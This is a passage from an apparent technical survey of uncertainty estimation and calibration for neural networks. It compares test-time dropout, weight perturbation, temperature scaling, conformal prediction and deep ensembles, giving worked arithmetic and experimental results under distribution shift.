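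Gruich and colleagues tested dropout with 50 runs per molecule on 16 data sets, including the eight above. The 90% intervals covered between 9% and 72% of the true values. On each of the eight data sets where they also trained a five-member ensemble, the ensemble's intervals covered more of the true values than the dropout intervals did. Neither method's intervals include measurement noise. Dropout prediction took 115 milliseconds per molecule, compared with 2.3 milliseconds for one run of the evidential network.

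Anyone who has the weights of a network trained without dropout can also insert dropout afterward. However, the network never learned to work with some of its units missing.

### Random changes to the weights

Mehrtash and colleagues developed parameter ensembling by perturbation (PEP) for users who have a network's weights and some labelled validation data, but not the training data. PEP creates members by adding random noise to the trained weights:

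θⱼ = θ\* + σεⱼ

Each εⱼ is a set of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The user averages the predictions of the altered networks and chooses the σ that gives this average the lowest log loss on the validation data. At σ = 0 all the members are copies of the original network, and if σ is too large the noise destroys what the network has learned. Mehrtash and colleagues usually found a clear best value between these extremes. This method amounts to a simple Laplace approximation in which one number tuned on validation data replaces the whole curvature matrix.

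For small σ, the average probability of the correct class is approximately

p + (σ²/2)Δp

where p is the original network's probability and Δp is the sum of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. PEP therefore helps on examples where random changes to the weights tend to raise the correct class's probability more than they lower it. A given rise also counts for more when p is small. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.06 reduces the log loss by 0.18, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 reduces it by only 0.01. This may be why PEP helped more as networks became more overfitted, since such networks sometimes give the correct class a very low probability.

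Mehrtash and colleagues tried PEP on six publicly available ImageNet networks, using ten altered copies of each. They chose σ on 5,000 images, chose a temperature on the same images for comparison, and tested on 45,000 others. The average log loss was 1.086 without correction, 1.070 with temperature scaling and 1.040 with PEP. PEP also slightly reduced the error rate of every network, which temperature scaling cannot do. PEP had the lower ECE on three of the networks, and temperature scaling had the lower ECE on the other three.

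On smaller networks, which they could afford to retrain, they also tested deep ensembles and test-time dropout. These are their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Error rate | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 33.0% | 1.063 | 11.7% |
| PEP | 32.9% | 0.982 | 4.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 33.0% | 0.956 | 1.3% |
| Test-time dropout | 27.2% | 0.798 | 7.1% |
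| Deep ensemble of ten | 22.9% | 0.709 | 8.9% |

The deep ensemble had the lowest error rate and log loss here and in the other four comparisons, which used CIFAR-100, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It had the lowest ECE only on the pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-100 its ECE was 12.0%, higher than a single network's 9.8%, probably because averaging made it underconfident. The comparison did not include an ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging.

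The dropout result also came from new networks, which Mehrtash and colleagues trained with dropout. Better training may account for part of the lower error rate, and someone who has only the finished network could not have obtained that benefit.

Temperature scaling had a lower log loss than PEP in all five of these comparisons, the reverse of the ImageNet result. Both methods need labelled validation data, but temperature scaling runs the network only once per prediction. A user with such data should therefore try temperature scaling first, and use PEP only if it lowers the log loss enough to justify the extra runs.

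### Gradients from the weights alone

Someone with neither training nor validation data can still measure how sensitive a prediction is to the weights. If a tiny change in the weights would greatly alter the prediction, the training data may not have settled the answer. Wang and Ji turn this idea into a score:

U(x) = Σ √p_c ‖∇ log p_c‖²

The sum runs over the classes, p_c is the probability of class c, and ∇ log p_c is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the weights. The square root stops the most probable class from dominating the sum. Wang and Ji also give later layers more weight and average the gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the input. This adds two settings that the user must choose, though the results changed little within the ranges tested.

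The theoretical justification is weak for real networks. It relies on approximating the posterior as a narrow normal distribution around the trained weights, an approximation that becomes accurate as the amount of training data goes to infinity. Wang and Ji's error bound is small only if the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights. A network with a million weights would need far more than a trillion examples. Wang and Ji acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to satisfy, but argue that the score can work even when they do not strictly hold.

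Their experiments compared the score with several of the methods above and with the entropy of the network's ordinary prediction, which costs nothing extra. One test measured how well each method ranked a network's errors, averaged over four image data sets. The other two measured how well it distinguished photographs of house numbers from the kind of images the network was trained on, using the AUROC. Higher is better in every column:

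| Method | Ranking errors | House numbers, CIFAR-10 network | House numbers, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.534 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.801 |
| Inserted dropout | 0.874 | 0.888 | 0.574 |
| Random changes to the weights | 0.863 | 0.893 | 0.510 |
| Gradient score | 0.904 | 0.923 | 0.881 |

The gradient score was hardly better than entropy for ranking errors, and the other three methods were worse. A user who mainly wants to know which answers to check gains almost nothing from any of them. The gradient score and the Laplace approximation were much more useful for recognising house numbers with the CIFAR-100 network, where entropy was little better than chance. Wang and Ji did not include a deep ensemble, so their results do not show how much a user loses if they cannot retrain.

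The score is also not a probability. A doctor can use it to decide which scans to review first, but not to conclude that a diagnosis has a 95% chance of being right. The score doesn't change the network's own confidence, and converting the score into a calibrated probability requires labelled examples.

A user without access to even the weights can still add noise to the input and measure how much the output changes. Wang and Ji also tested this method. With the CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC was 0.865 for house numbers but only 0.411, worse than chance, for photographs of scenes.

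### Data, access and cost

The table lists what each method requires and gives the compute for prediction relative to one run of a single network.

| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Full labelled training set | Training recipe | M trainings; M runs per prediction |
| Cross-validation ensemble | Full labelled training set, with part withheld from each member | Training recipe | M slightly smaller trainings, often already done; M runs |
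| Fine-tuned copies | Labelled data for the new task | Weights that the user can change | M fine-tunings; M runs |
| Laplace approximation | Training data, to estimate curvature | Weights and derivatives | One curvature calculation; one run per set of sampled weights |
| Test-time dropout | None after training | A network trained with dropout, and control over how it runs | Often dozens of runs |
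| Inserted dropout | None | Weights and control over how the network runs | Several runs |
| PEP | Labelled validation data, to choose σ | Weights | A short search for σ; about ten runs |
| Gradient score | None, but gives no probability | Weights and gradients | Gradients for every class; several runs on noisy inputs |
| Noise added to the input | None, but gives no probability | Output probabilities only | Several runs |

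## What calibration needs from held-out data

A user can correct a trained network's confidence with only some labelled examples, without its training set or training recipe. The correction can fail if the network was trained on those examples, if their labels are wrong, or if there are too few. The examples must also be exchangeable with the cases the network is used on, which means that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution.

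### Examples the network has not seen

Suppose a network classifies all of its training examples correctly, and someone fits a temperature on those same examples. For one example, let mⱼ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of a wrong class j. The log loss at temperature T is

log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ / T))

Every mⱼ is positive because the network's answer is right, so every term in the sum shrinks towards 0 as T falls. With two classes and a difference of 2, the loss is 0.127 at T = 1, 0.018 at T = 0.5 and 0.00005 at T = 0.2. So no temperature above 0 minimises the loss, and fitting T pushes every confidence towards 1.

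A few mistakes on the training data barely improve a temperature fitted to that data. If the network gets one training example in 1,000 wrong and always favours its answer by a logit of 2, the best temperature is 0.29, which raises its confidence from 0.88 to 0.999. If it is right on only 80% of new inputs, its confidence should have been lowered to 0.80.

The same problem occurs when the held-out set is small and the network happens to make no mistakes on it. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses Laplace smoothing to guard against this, a standard technique that keeps estimated frequencies from being exactly 0 or 1.

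### Reused validation data and leaked test data

Guo and colleagues say engineers can calibrate on the same validation set they used to choose the network's settings. This is much safer than calibrating on training data, because the network's weights were not fitted to the validation examples. But choosing the version with the best validation result favours versions that happened to do well on those examples by chance.

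Suppose an engineer trains 200 versions of a network, all 80% accurate on new inputs, and keeps the one that does best on 1,000 validation images. Each version's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions made independent mistakes, the best would appear to be about 83.5% accurate, and a correction fitted on the same images would leave its average confidence about 3.5 points too high. With 10,000 validation images, the excess would be 1.1 points. Real versions share many mistakes, so the excess is usually smaller.

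Experiments by Berta and colleagues on tabular data suggest that this reuse is tolerable. For each of 1,365 combinations of a model, a data set and a test split, they tried up to 200 random configurations and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For most of the models, the validation log loss also determined when training stopped. They then fitted corrections on the same validation predictions and scored them on separate test data. Structured matrix scaling still lowered the log loss by 0.021 on average, and temperature scaling by 0.015. They did not compare this with calibration on fresh data, so how much the reuse hurts calibration, if at all, is unknown.

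The data used to fit a calibration correction cannot show how well the correction works. Histogram binning sets each bin's output to the frequency observed in that bin, so its ECE on the calibration set is zero by construction. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this is true even with one bin for every example, when the correction just reproduces the labels.

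Leaks between data sets can be hard to notice. Suppose a network's answers with 0.95 confidence are right 80% of the time on new images and always right on images from its training set. If a quarter of the calibration images at that confidence are copies of training images, their accuracy is 85%, and the correction outputs 0.85 instead of 0.80. If a quarter of the test images at that confidence are also copies, their accuracy is 85% too, so the error won't show up in the test. Near-copies can have a similar effect, so a hospital with several scans of each patient should keep all of a patient's scans in the same set, whether that is training, calibration or test.

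### Labels that define the right answer

Wrong labels in the calibration set limit how confident a network can be after correction. Suppose there are two classes and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. A network that is right 99% of the time will match only 94.1% of the labels, so the correction will make it underconfident.

If the error rate r is known, one can undo this. A true frequency a appears in the labels as a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r, so

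a = (observed frequency − r) / (1 − 2r)

For an observed frequency of 0.941 and r = 0.05, this gives 0.99. If sampling noise had raised the observed frequency to 0.96, the result would be 1.01, which isn't a probability. Dividing by 0.9 also magnifies the sampling noise, so reaching the same precision takes about 23% more labels.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a calibration guarantee for histogram binning when each example has several unreliable labels. The guarantee requires the user to choose the bins independently of the data that determine their values. The method's estimates can fall outside 0 to 1, so the final predictor restricts them to that range.

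Experts can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. If 60 of 100 radiologists call a scan malignant, the majority label is "malignant". A network that predicts "malignant" with confidence 1 on every such scan is perfectly calibrated against majority labels, but a randomly chosen radiologist would choose that label only 60% of the time.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this choice matters. The study used CIFAR-10 photographs that about 51 people each had labelled, and pairs of sentences that 100 people each had judged. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The sentence pairs came from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary single labels and another on the shares of human votes for half of the test examples, then compared the two on the other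 half. The vote score below is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares, so lower is better:

| Model and data | Vote score, single-label temperature | Vote score, vote-share temperature | ECE against majority, single-label temperature | ECE against majority, vote-share temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 0.139 | 0.136 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
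| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.184 | 0.140 | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.206 | 0.156 | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 0.318 | 0.265 | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 0.302 | 0.169 | 24.1% | 4.1% |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 0.284 | 0.165 | 20.4% | 5.4% |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.232 | 0.158 | 14.9% | 5.4% |

The vote-share temperature gave a better vote score for all six language models and all three image networks in the study. It was about 1.3 times the single-label temperature for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times for sentences. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

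A second cause of the large gaps for sentences is probably that the single-label temperature was fitted to easier examples than the test sentences, which came from a collection that highlights ambiguous cases. Fitting to easier examples would make that temperature too low by either standard. In five of the six language experiments, the vote-share temperature also reduced the ECE against majority labels, where the single-label temperature should have done better. The photographs don't show this problem, and their gap was only 0.002 to 0.003.

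Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size. The evidence is weak because the differences between image networks are tiny and the order reverses on MNLI, a result Dogah treats as inconclusive. The largest model had only 340 million parameters.

Dogah recommends collecting several labels for each calibration example where possible. A cheaper alternative is to use one randomly chosen person's label for each example. This gives the same expected log loss at any temperature as the full vote shares, but the fitted temperature is noisier. Using the majority vote instead removes the disagreement between labelers from the data.

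### How many examples

If a network is right with probability p on n independent examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A bin of 50 examples with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 0.057, so the true accuracy could be 70% or 90%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 at 90% accuracy takes 900 examples. Fifteen bins of that size would need 13,500 examples.

Temperature scaling needs fewer examples than binning because it uses all of them to estimate a single number. If the accuracy is about 80%, 1,000 examples determine the overall level of confidence with a standard error of 0.013. Dividing the same examples equally among ten bins gives each bin a standard error of 0.04. This advantage depends on one temperature being suitable for all inputs.

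Very high confidence takes the most held-out data to verify. If the error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. This equals 5% when e is about 3/n, so zero errors in 300 cases rule out, at the 95% level, only error rates above about 1%. Supporting a claim of at most one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, all of them answers given with a confidence of about 0.9999. If one error turns up, the number needed rises to about 47,000. A temperature fitted on 1,000 examples can still produce a confidence of 0.9999, but its accuracy then depends on whether the formula still holds where there are almost no data to check it.

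### Why matrix scaling overfitted

Guo and colleagues fitted matrix scaling's 10,100 parameters for a ResNet-110 on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, only about 50 per class. The scaling raised the network's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%.

By a classical approximation, fitting d parameters on n examples adds about d/(2n) to the expected log loss on new data. Here that is 0.0001 for temperature scaling, 0.02 for vector scaling and 1.01 for matrix scaling. The approximation assumes far more examples than parameters, so the last figure is only a rough guide, but the measured log loss was 1.52 higher for matrix scaling than for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and so requires only 110 parameters, matrix scaling reduced the same design's ECE from 4.6% to 1.0%.

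With so many parameters, matrix scaling can classify nearly all the calibration images correctly, including those the network got wrong. Minimizing log loss then keeps increasing the weights and the confidence, as it does when someone fits a temperature on training data. Many of the resulting confident answers on new images are wrong.

Berta and colleagues used a different program to fit the parameters and got an even worse result. Unpenalised matrix scaling raised the log loss of five CIFAR-100 networks by between 8 and 38. The result may have been worse because their program got closer to the minimum on the calibration set, where the weights are larger. Structured matrix scaling reduced the log loss of all five networks by between 0.27 and 0.97.

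The difference comes from the penalties mentioned earlier. The method first applies temperature scaling, so that the logits of different networks have a similar scale. It then penalises the separate factors for each class, the effects of one class's logit on another's, and the shifts. When there are few examples, the penalties are strong and keep the result close to temperature scaling.

Even simpler functions can calibrate poorly when there are many classes. On ImageNet, vector scaling has 2,000 parameters. Fitted without penalties, it lowered one network's log loss by 0.015 and raised another's by 0.007, while a single temperature lowered the two losses by 0.047 and 0.035.

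### Sample bounds

Kumar and colleagues derived how the required number of calibration examples grows with the target error ε and the number of bins B. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds are:

| Method | Growth | With B = 100 and ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Platt or temperature scaling | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Histogram binning | B/ε² | 40,000 |
| Scaling-binning | 1/ε² + B | 500 |

The last column shows relative sizes, not actual requirements. Scaling-binning, Kumar and colleagues' own method, first fits a smooth function such as Platt scaling, then divides the inputs into bins of equal size and outputs the function's average value in each bin. Histogram binning instead averages the labels, which vary much more because each is 0 or 1. In a bin where the fitted values are spread evenly between 0.78 and 0.82, their standard deviation is about 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the labels. When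 Kumar and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images with 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

The bounds for the two scaling methods assume that some function in the chosen family fits well. Scaling-binning is guaranteed a squared calibration error of at most twice that of the best function in the family, plus ε². If no temperature calibrates the network well, more data will not help. Binning the outputs lets the user measure the calibration error that remains.

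Measuring calibration error also takes data. The usual estimate adds up the squared gaps between prediction and frequency across B bins, including the part due to chance, and needs a number of examples proportional to B. Kumar and colleagues show that subtracting an estimate of the chance part makes the number needed proportional to √B instead. In a bin of 50 examples with a prediction of 0.80 and a frequency of 0.74, the squared gap is 0.0036. The estimated chance part is 0.74 × 0.26 / 49, or 0.0039, which is larger than the squared gap, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration.

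Some guarantees for histogram binning hold whatever the distribution of the data. With ten bins and a 10% chance of failure, the one in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) needs about 17,500 examples to ensure that a prediction is within 0.1 of the true frequency. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) reduced this to about 1,500, or 2,900 for a guarantee that covers all ten bins at once. In an experiment on credit card defaults, 500 examples were enough to meet the target of the weaker of these two guarantees.

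The earlier proof required separate examples for choosing the bin edges and for estimating the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas showed that this split is unnecessary when each bin holds the same number of examples. Once the edges are fixed, the examples between two neighbouring edges behave like independent draws from that range. With probability at least 1 − α, every bin is then within

ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) )

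of the true frequency, with n/B rounded down. This formula excludes the examples that define the edges from the averages, and including them adds at most B/n or so. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which give errors of at most 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. Ten bins that are all guaranteed to be within 0.01 would need about 265,000 examples.

### Split conformal prediction

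A user with few calibration examples can ask for a weaker guarantee. Split conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Train the network and set aside n labelled calibration examples.
2. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the true class.
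3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For 90% coverage, α = 0.1.
4. For a new input, compute the score each possible label would have, and include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains the first two.

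The guarantee follows from counting. If the new example is exchangeable with the 99 calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. Ties can only raise the coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the network does not have to be correct. A bad network still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are larger and less useful.

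The method needs at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 9,999 for 99.99%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the method can guarantee that coverage only by including every label in the set.

Coverage differs from calibrated confidence because it is an average over all inputs, including those with large sets. If a 90% set contains only "cat", the chance that "cat" is right may not be 90%.

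### Coverage on average and for a group

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually has only one and keeps using the threshold it produced. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if the examples are independent draws and no scores tie, the threshold's long-run coverage follows a beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so the hospital could easily end up with 86% or 94% coverage.

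The distribution of coverage across calibration sets depends only on the number of calibration examples, n, and the target error rate, α, not on the network or the data. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives a similar result for a finite batch of new cases and uses it to choose the size of the calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes about 1,000 examples as enough for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) reports that, at that size and a 90% target, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%.

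Prediction sets with exactly 90% coverage can still fail completely on some inputs. If 10% of patients have a rare disease, the sets could miss it every time and still cover 90% of all patients. Measuring coverage separately for small and large sets is a useful check. A hospital can also guarantee coverage for each group of patients by giving each group its own threshold, but each group then needs its own calibration set, so twenty groups with 1,000 examples each would need 20,000 examples. Separate thresholds can't guarantee coverage for each individual input, because a calibration set rarely contains even two identical scans.

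Calibrated probabilities have the same limitation, and it is harder to overcome when groups overlap, as women, smokers and people over 70 do. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) studies how many examples are needed to learn a predictor that is calibrated within every group at once. Calibration over the whole population to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples, because always predicting the overall frequency is enough. With a fixed number of groups, the requirement still grows as 1/ε², because one can divide the population into cells by group membership and predict the average outcome in each, although every added group can double the number of cells. If the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, the requirement becomes about 1/ε³, ignoring logarithms. For ε = 0.01, that is an increase from 10,000 examples to 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

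These are worst-case results, and their measure of error weights each group by its share of the population. With ε = 0.01, they therefore don't limit the calibration error for a group that makes up 1% of cases. Limiting the error for small groups requires a smaller ε and still more data.

### Cross-fitting

Every example set aside for calibration is one fewer for training. Cross-fitting avoids this loss by using every example for both purposes, but never with the same network. Engineers split the data into K parts and train K networks by cross-validation, each on all but one part. They then pool each network's predictions for the part it did not train on and use them to fit one correction.

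With 1,000 labelled examples, holding out 200 leaves 800 for training and gives the measured accuracy a standard error of 0.028 if the network is right 80% of the time. Five-fold cross-fitting also trains each network on 800 examples, but it produces held-out predictions for all 1,000, which reduces the standard error to about 0.013. The five training runs take four times as much computation as one run on the full data set, and eight folds would take seven times as much.

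Berta and colleagues pooled predictions this way from eight-fold cross-validation in their tabular experiments. The improvements on test data show that the approach can work, but they did not compare it with using a single held-out set. The pooled predictions were also not completely independent of training, because for most of the models the same held-out part was used to decide when to stop training.

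The correction also has to suit the network that will use it, but cross-fitting produces K networks. If the engineers average their predictions, the average is less confident than the individual predictions used to fit the correction, so the corrected result may be underconfident, as in the earlier experiments on calibrating members separately. If they instead train a final network on all the data, it may be more accurate than the K networks and have a different calibration error, with no unused examples left to check it. The guarantee of split conformal prediction also does not carry over automatically, because the calibration scores and the new score come from different networks. With plenty of labelled data, a single held-out set avoids these problems and requires less computation.

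## When deployment data differ from the training and calibration data

A correction that is exactly right on the calibration data can be wrong in use, even if the network has not changed. Suppose a network reads scans for two groups of patients. Of its answers with 0.9 confidence, 95% are right for group A and 70% for group B. In the calibration set, group A accounts for 80% of these answers, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 and the confidence needs no correction. At a hospital where group A accounts for only 20% of these answers, their accuracy is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75, so a confidence of 0.9 is too high.

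A larger calibration set with the original mix would only make the estimate of 0.90 more precise. Split conformal prediction can also lose its coverage, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. A deep ensemble might do better. If group B was rare in the training data, the members may disagree about its patients, and averaging their predictions then lowers the confidence where it is too high. In experiments, this happens to some extent, but not reliably.

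### The 2019 experiments

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on images, text and advertising records, fitted temperatures on unshifted validation data, and tested the methods on data increasingly different from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. The advertising data had 37 million records, which they shifted by replacing categorical entries with random ones at an adjustable rate. The deep ensembles had ten members.

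Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift increased. The methods had similarly low ECEs on clean and slightly corrupted images. Under stronger corruption, the ECE of the temperature-scaled networks rose sharply, though it usually stayed below that of the unscaled networks. Ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE at these corruption levels. Five members provided most of the benefit, and increasing the number to 50 added a little more.

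The text classifiers were trained on posts about ten discussion topics and then tested on posts about ten others, so none of their answers could be right. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain about these posts than about familiar ones. Temperature scaling hardly raised the uncertainty on the unfamiliar posts.

On the shifted advertising records, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. This can happen when the fitted temperature is below 1. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.88 on every input and is right 92% of the time on the calibration data. The best temperature is 0.82, which raises the confidence to 0.92. If a shift then reduces the accuracy to 80%, the expected Brier score is 0.174 with the correction and 0.166 without it. Ensembles that are underconfident on familiar data, as Rahaman and Thiery's were, need a temperature below 1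 and so run this risk.

Other methods outperformed ensembles in some tests. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, a Bayesian method had the best Brier score under strong shift, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. On the advertising data, test-time dropout did better than the ensembles once more than 60% of the categorical entries were random.

Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles did better just because they had more weights. Single networks with twice as many filters in each layer were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals under moderate and strong shift. Abe and colleagues later found that single networks that matched an ensemble on familiar data also matched it on shifted data. Both results can be true if doubling the filters did not raise the single networks to the ensemble's level.

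### Unseen ages, breeds and subtypes

Blur makes an image look wrong, but many shifts in practice bring in normal-looking examples of a known class. A face classifier may meet older people than it saw in training, for instance. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, built tests of this kind. They trained a gender classifier on faces aged 18 to 59 and tested it on other ages. They also trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs and tested it on unseen breeds, and trained another to recognise four broad groups of animals and tested it on unseen kinds. They fitted temperatures on familiar images only, and their ensembles had ten members:

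| Task | ECE, familiar images, single network | ECE, unfamiliar images, single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Ensemble with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.3% | 10.9% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Cat or dog | 1.0% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Animal group | 4.8% | 18.7% | 11.8% | 13.8% | 8.0% |

The last three columns are for unfamiliar images. Both remedies helped, and combining them helped most, but the combination's ECE on unfamiliar images was still higher than the single network's on familiar ones. Errors often had very high confidence. The gender classifier's answers with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for an unfamiliar age group as for a familiar one.

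Temperature scaling helped here because the networks were already overconfident on familiar images. The temperature that corrected this also lowered confidence on unfamiliar images, where the networks were even more overconfident. But the fitted temperatures were still too low for the unfamiliar images. Li and Hoiem found that higher temperatures would generally have reduced the log loss on those images with little harm to predictions on familiar ones.

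Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) ran much larger tests in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of each category's subtypes, then tested them on subtypes absent from training. Their largest data set, drawn from ImageNet, has 25 categories with 383 seen and 3,872 unseen subtypes. For a 50-layer residual network, accuracy fell from 91.0% on seen subtypes to 60.7% on unseen ones, while average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

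They then fitted corrections on held-out images of the seen subtypes. These are the ECEs for the same network design on four data sets:

| Data set | Seen subtypes, temperature scaling | Unseen subtypes, no correction | Unseen subtypes, temperature scaling | Unseen subtypes, vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 1.4% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| Living things, 17 categories | 2.2% | 27.6% | 19.6% | 25.3% |
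| Objects, 26 categories | 1.6% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Plants and animals, 25 orders | 1.4% | 19.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

In a test on seen subtypes alone, temperature scaling would have seemed to almost solve the problem. Its effect on unseen subtypes was largest for the plants and animals, where the uncorrected network had an ECE of 10.3% on seen species. The fitted temperature there was 1.65, compared with 1.2 for the 25 ImageNet categories, where the network was nearly calibrated on seen subtypes. Temperature scaling may therefore make little correction on unfamiliar data when the network is already well calibrated on familiar data.

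The network's confidence also fell less on unseen subtypes than on corrupted images. Su and colleagues corrupted images of seen subtypes until accuracy fell by as much as it had on unseen subtypes. Across the four data sets, average confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. Tests on blurred and noisy images may therefore overstate how well prepared a network is for new cases.

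More varied training data reduced overconfidence on unseen subtypes. Among the 25 ImageNet categories, this overconfidence was lowest in those with many seen subtypes, such as dogs. When Su and colleagues increased the number of seen subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of images per category the same, the gap in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet also reduced the gap on the 25 categories, from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

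### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found that temperature scaling helped even less with satellite images. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and left the encoders unchanged. They fitted temperatures on 400 clear images and added simulated cloud to the test images. At the third of five severity levels, average accuracy over four data sets fell from 84% to 34%. For encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. For encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 0.241 to 0.251.

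Ensembles of five reduced the ECE at this severity, but large errors remained. The benefit varied between encoders and did not always last as the cloud thickened. For one satellite encoder, ensembling lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third severity and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

All five ensemble members used the same frozen encoder and differed only in the linear classifier on top, so they were not separately trained networks. Minimising log loss for a linear classifier is a convex problem, so different starting weights lead towards the same solution. If the encoder maps a clouded forest to nearly the same numbers as a lake, all five classifiers receive the same misleading input. The result is a reason for caution about ensembles that save computation by sharing one pretrained encoder, but it is weak evidence about ensembles whose members each learn their own encoder.

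Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason for the confident errors. Corrupting the inputs changed the outputs of satellite encoders less than those of the other encoders, but reduced accuracy about as much. A classifier that receives almost unchanged outputs from its encoder stays about as confident. However, this is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one encoder with stable outputs was the least overconfident of all.

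Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a distribution over functions, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud. But it tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, so a user would need to know how cloudy the deployment images will be before choosing it. Declining to answer the least confident 10% of cases raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to about zero as corruption increased.

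### Errors that members share

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members make different errors. In regression, member m's error on an input is b + dₘ, where b is the part all members share and the dₘ average to zero. Averaging many members removes dₘ and leaves b. The members' disagreement depends only on dₘ. If b is 10 and the dₘ have a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's prediction is wrong by about 10, but the error estimated from its members' spread is only about 1. Adding members doesn't change the error or the spread much.

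Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained eight networks on ten data points to predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them. The networks were accurate near those points, but at longer distances, where there were no data, all eight were wrong in much the same way.

The direction of the shared error depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with S-shaped functions underestimated the energy at long distances. Networks whose functions continue in a straight line overestimated it, probably because they extended the slope of the nearest training points. When Kahle and Zipoli gave each unit a randomly chosen activation function, the members differed more outside the training range, and their spread indicated the error better. Sampling the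 weights from a Bayesian posterior worked better still, but they could do this only for the tiny two-atom network.

They also tested ensembles of eight on the forces between atoms in three larger systems, using configurations with higher temperatures or energies than those in training. For an aluminium surface and for liquid water, the errors were about ten times the spread of the members' predictions. To cover 90% of the errors, one would have to multiply the spread by 14 for aluminium and 7.7 for water. If the spread were the correct standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the factor would be about 1.6. Noise can hardly explain the difference, because the labels came from physical calculations rather than measurements.

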